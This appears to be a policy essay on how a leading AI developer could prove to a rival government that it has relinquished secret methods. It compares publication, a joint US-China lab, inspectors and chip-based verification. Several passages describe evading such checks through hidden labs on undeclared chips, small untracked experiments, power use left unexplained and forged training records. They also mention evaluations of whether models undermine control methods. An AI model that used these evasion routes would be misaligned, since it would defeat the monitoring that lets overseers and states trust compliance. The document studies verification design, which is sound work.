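If these guesses are about right, publication would narrow the rival's gap by less than two months more than letting auditors and researchers come and go would. The group says it has no special expertise in security, so the percentages could easily be wrong. Even so, a rival government that placed its own people inside could probably learn much of what it wanted without publication.

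The group prefers publication mainly because it would help governments make better decisions. Officials would have to judge which methods were too dangerous, and the best-informed experts now work for the companies those officials would be regulating. If the evidence were public, anyone could find mistakes in a company's safety argument. Reassuring a rival has little to do with this preference, since the group requires all four regimes it considers to let the United States and China verify the deal without trusting each other, and it thinks all four could do so.

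Second, openness would make it harder to abuse power, for example by secretly training a model to be loyal to the company or government that built it. The group also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers think models are safer if they reason in words people can read, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable reasoning in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, a company could wait, because it would notice if a competitor tried.

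Another argument for publication does apply to the leader and its rival. If the logs were public, thousands of people could analyse them in ways a cheating government could not predict. A small, overworked team of auditors would probably be easier to fool.

### Why the plan depends on monitoring chips

A single release goes out of date as soon as the leader's researchers find something new. Total research transparency avoids this because the data centre would record experiments as they happened, so the leader would not choose what to publish. The rival would then need to know whether anyone was doing research on chips outside the system. That would be easier than getting a complete list of the leader's methods, because chips are much easier to count than ideas.

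The plan therefore reassures the rival only if monitoring leaves no room for hidden research. Suppose the leader runs a secret laboratory on undeclared chips. Its researchers could read everything in *P*, the set of published methods, including the rival's work, and keep their own discoveries to themselves. They would then know more than everyone else, who would know only *P*. The honest laboratories' openness would strengthen the secret one by letting it start from the best methods in the world.

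The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback. Plan A tries to limit it by slowing down research on algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs. It would also steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed around particular chips, which would leave secret projects less to copy. But this works against relinquishment, because a company keeps its advantage when outsiders can't easily copy its improvements.

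Monitoring might also miss small experiments, because a researcher can test an idea on a few dozen chips, which are much harder to track than a large data centre. Such experiments would be less useful than they are today, because techniques that work in small tests may fail in large ones, and the leader couldn't run the large test without putting the method on record. But the leader could still collect promising ideas and test them all at once if the agreement collapsed.

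### Who would pay for openness

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains why the plan is attractive and why it probably won't happen. Its author works at the evaluator METR and had recently run a study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in an unreadable form, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact what they had told METR, so for months only a few of its staff could discuss all the evidence. When more people could discuss it, they raised new considerations. Someone looking for secret methods would have the same difficulty with questions, since it is hard to ask about a method one has never heard of.

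The author's main reservation is political. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. Much of the rest of that lead comes from compute, where Plan A would also restrict competition. The author therefore expects a more limited system in which outside organisations audit the companies.

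A leader that wants to give up its advantage would publish in order to lose its lead. But the American government would make the deal, and private companies would own most of the secrets. The reasoning in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* suggests that companies forced to disclose them might demand compensation, which could be enormous.

Critics of Plan A add that a company that discovered a method would still have a head start, so openness might not weaken the incentive to race as much as the AI Futures Project hopes.

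### Telling only the rival

If the leader gave its methods only to the rival, it would end its exclusivity there without helping criminals or other governments. It would also keep more leverage. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares know-how as long as the other side doesn't race. If the rival broke the bargain, a leader sharing privately could stop sharing with it, but a leader that published its methods would have to stop publishing to everyone.

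Fewer people can check a private handover than can check a publication. If the leader publishes, its former employees, its competitors and thousands of outside engineers might notice that a step is missing. If it sends the files to one government, only that government's experts will examine them. The leader's own researchers may never find out what that government received, so they can't report that something is missing.

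Goldstein and Salib (2025) discuss a similar problem with sharing models in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the United States and China could stay level by giving each other their best models, but either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. They also reject disarmament, because giving up advanced AI would mean losing its civilian benefits, which they expect to matter even more than its military uses.

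Their solution is for the two countries to run the world's best AI laboratory together. The countries would merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and hire the best researchers from both countries. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the laboratory so that it could build the world's largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because the best model is not much use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

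A joint laboratory could close more of the gap between the two sides than publication could. Researchers from both countries would learn the methods by using them together, so they would also pick up skills that nobody had written down. In the earlier example, a 1.5-fold edge in such skills kept the rival two months further behind after full publication. A joint laboratory could remove most of that edge, and sharing chips would close an even larger part of the gap.

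A joint laboratory would not fully solve the credibility problem. Each country would still have to believe that the other had no better laboratory of its own, and a secret laboratory could use everything its government learned from the joint one. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory staying ahead because it has the best people and the most resources. That would make it expensive to compete in secret, but it wouldn't prove that nobody was doing so.

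*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests how a rival might check directly for an inferior version. Two countries could agree to give each other access to their best models. Inspectors would verify that the answers came from the declared model and that it outperformed the developer's other models. To do this, they would have to know about every large group of chips that could be running a better model. A private exchange therefore has the same problem of hidden research as Plan A.

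### Telling inspectors

In 1946 the Americans proposed to give their later atomic secrets to an international authority instead of directly to the Soviet Union. AI companies have recently started to show some of their secrets to outside evaluators. These evaluators assess safety rather than reassure a foreign rival, but the terms they work under show what a company will let outsiders see and publish.

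In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

Anthropic offered much better terms in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and can use its equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.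 It gave compute and training information as examples, and secret know-how clearly belongs in the same category.

Redactions can remove most of what an outsider would want to know. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether this affected important findings. It used this right to list, in general terms, the evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have drawn different conclusions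 from it.

A report like this might make a rival more suspicious, because it confirms that the company has information that would help its competitors but doesn't reveal what that information is.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI says that assessors can publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly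 what limits it worked under.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. A rival would also need continuous access, because a six-week visit would not reveal methods that the company discovers afterwards.

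None of these evaluators has the job of finding unpublished methods, but a similar team could do it. In the earlier example, the leader had published one method, and the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader had another fell to 17% after silence and a successful replication. Suppose that inspectors with access to the leader's staff and code would have a 70% chance of finding a second method if one existed. If they found nothing, the rival's estimate would fall to about 6%. Inspectors can therefore make a publication more convincing by looking for methods it left out.

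Inspection without publication would not end the leader's exclusivity, because the inspectors would learn the methods but the rival would learn only what they could report. Inspectors whom both sides trusted would also be hard to find. A foreign government might not believe a team that the leader had chosen and whose reports it could redact. If the team included the rival's own citizens, they could memorise the methods and take them home. The AI Futures Project expects that people who regularly entered and left research data centres would report most of the algorithms to their governments. An inspectorate that the rival trusted might therefore gradually disclose the methods to the rival.

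AI inspectors might avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues point out that AI agents could investigate a company's systems flexibly and then have their memories wiped, once such agents are capable and reliable enough. The two sides would have to share control of the computers running the agents, or one side might keep a copy of what the agents had seen.

### Checking use without seeing the methods

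A rival may not need to know the leader's methods if it can verify what the leader does with them. Lawfare describes the basic technique, in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data. The other country sees only the result, but can confirm that the correct program ran on the correct data.

Baker and colleagues explain how this could work for rules on large-scale AI. They build their system around chips because thousands of chips take up a lot of space and have few other uses, whereas an algorithm takes up almost no space at all. Each side would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for, in a protected form that the other side couldn't read. Verifiers would then have to establish that

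1. the declared training runs and other uses really happened as described,
2. those uses followed the rules,
3. known data centres were not doing anything large and undeclared, and
4. nobody had hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

The verifier could check a training run by choosing short stretches of it at random and having a separate group of chips repeat them. If the results roughly matched the leader's records, the leader probably did what it had declared. The verifier would supply and guard these chips to keep the leader from tampering with them. The leader would control everything that left the room holding the chips, so the verifier would learn little more than whether the run had passed. If 5% of the stretches were false, a random check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. This assumes that the leader can't invent records that pass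 the test, and researchers don't yet have a complete way to prevent that.

The leader must also be unable to rewrite its records once it knows what the verifier will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes devices on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. They would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, of all the data that passed through. An auditor could later ask for any piece of that data. The leader would send the original to a secure facility, which would check whether it matched the hash and complied with the agreement.

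Verifiers could also test the finished model without seeing its weights or learning how the leader trained it. This is especially useful when methods are secret, because a cap on compute favours the side with more efficient methods, whereas a limit on what models can do applies equally to both sides. But Baker and colleagues warn that a test score may not capture the danger a government wants to prevent, and writing better rules remains an unsolved problem.

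Rough measurements are not enough to rule out secret work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the amount of compute in a training run or the share of compute used for training, reveal too little about hidden development. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ FLOP. If power meters in a data centre with 100,000 of these chips left 5% of the activity unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could do the same training in a little over two days. They could also run many of the smaller experiments that lead to new methods.

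Most of the necessary equipment is also far from ready. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably evade the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. One option is security features built into the AI chips, but such features have a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection could start much sooner, although nobody knows how reliable they would be against a government that chose a small, loyal team.

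Verification can also reveal secrets by accident. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a series of summary reports on chip use, which might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring records and power use to work out when the next model was due. The monitored side would therefore want to provide less data, but this would leave more doubt about whether it was complying, and its rival would ask for more access.

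Daley compares this to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. To avoid a similar deadlock over AI, Daley wants verification systems to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the inspectors might learn, and to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept.

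Even perfect checks would leave the leader with its secret know-how. The leader could use it within the agreement's rules, or without any limits if it left the agreement. Such checks might satisfy a rival worried about what the leader was about to build, but they would do little for one worried about falling permanently behind.

### Comparing the options

The table assumes that each arrangement works as its supporters intend.

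| Option | What it proves | To whom | How far it levels the rival | What it spreads | Can the leader reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single publication | The published methods are no longer exclusive | Everyone | Methods, but not chips or unwritten skills | The published methods, to everyone | No |
| Total research transparency | Research on monitored chips stays public | Everyone | Methods, including most new ones | Most methods, to everyone | It can stop future releases but not recall past ones |
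| Disclosure to the rival | The rival has the methods it received | The rival | Methods, and some skills if experts explain them | The methods, to one government | It can stop sharing but not recall what it shared |
| Joint laboratory | Both countries have the laboratory's models and methods | Both governments | Methods, skills and much of the compute | The methods, to both countries | It can leave, but staff remember what they learned |
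| Inspectors | Whatever the inspectors may report | Anyone who trusts them | Hardly at all | Little, unless inspectors leak | It can end their access |
| Confidential checks on chips | Large-scale uses of chips followed the rules | Parties to the agreement | Not at all | Almost nothing | It can leave and use its secret methods freely |

Unlike a private handover, publication also lets third countries see what the leader has given up, which matters if the leader has more than one rival.

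Publication and inspection can also make each other easier. Daley notes that monitoring might expose valuable secrets, but a leader that has already published its methods has fewer to protect. It could let inspectors read its code and watch its experiments without revealing much that isn't already in the public archive. The leader might still want to hide military projects, or how quickly it could bring more chips into use. But it would depend much less on equipment, most of it not yet built, that can check a training run without revealing the methods used.
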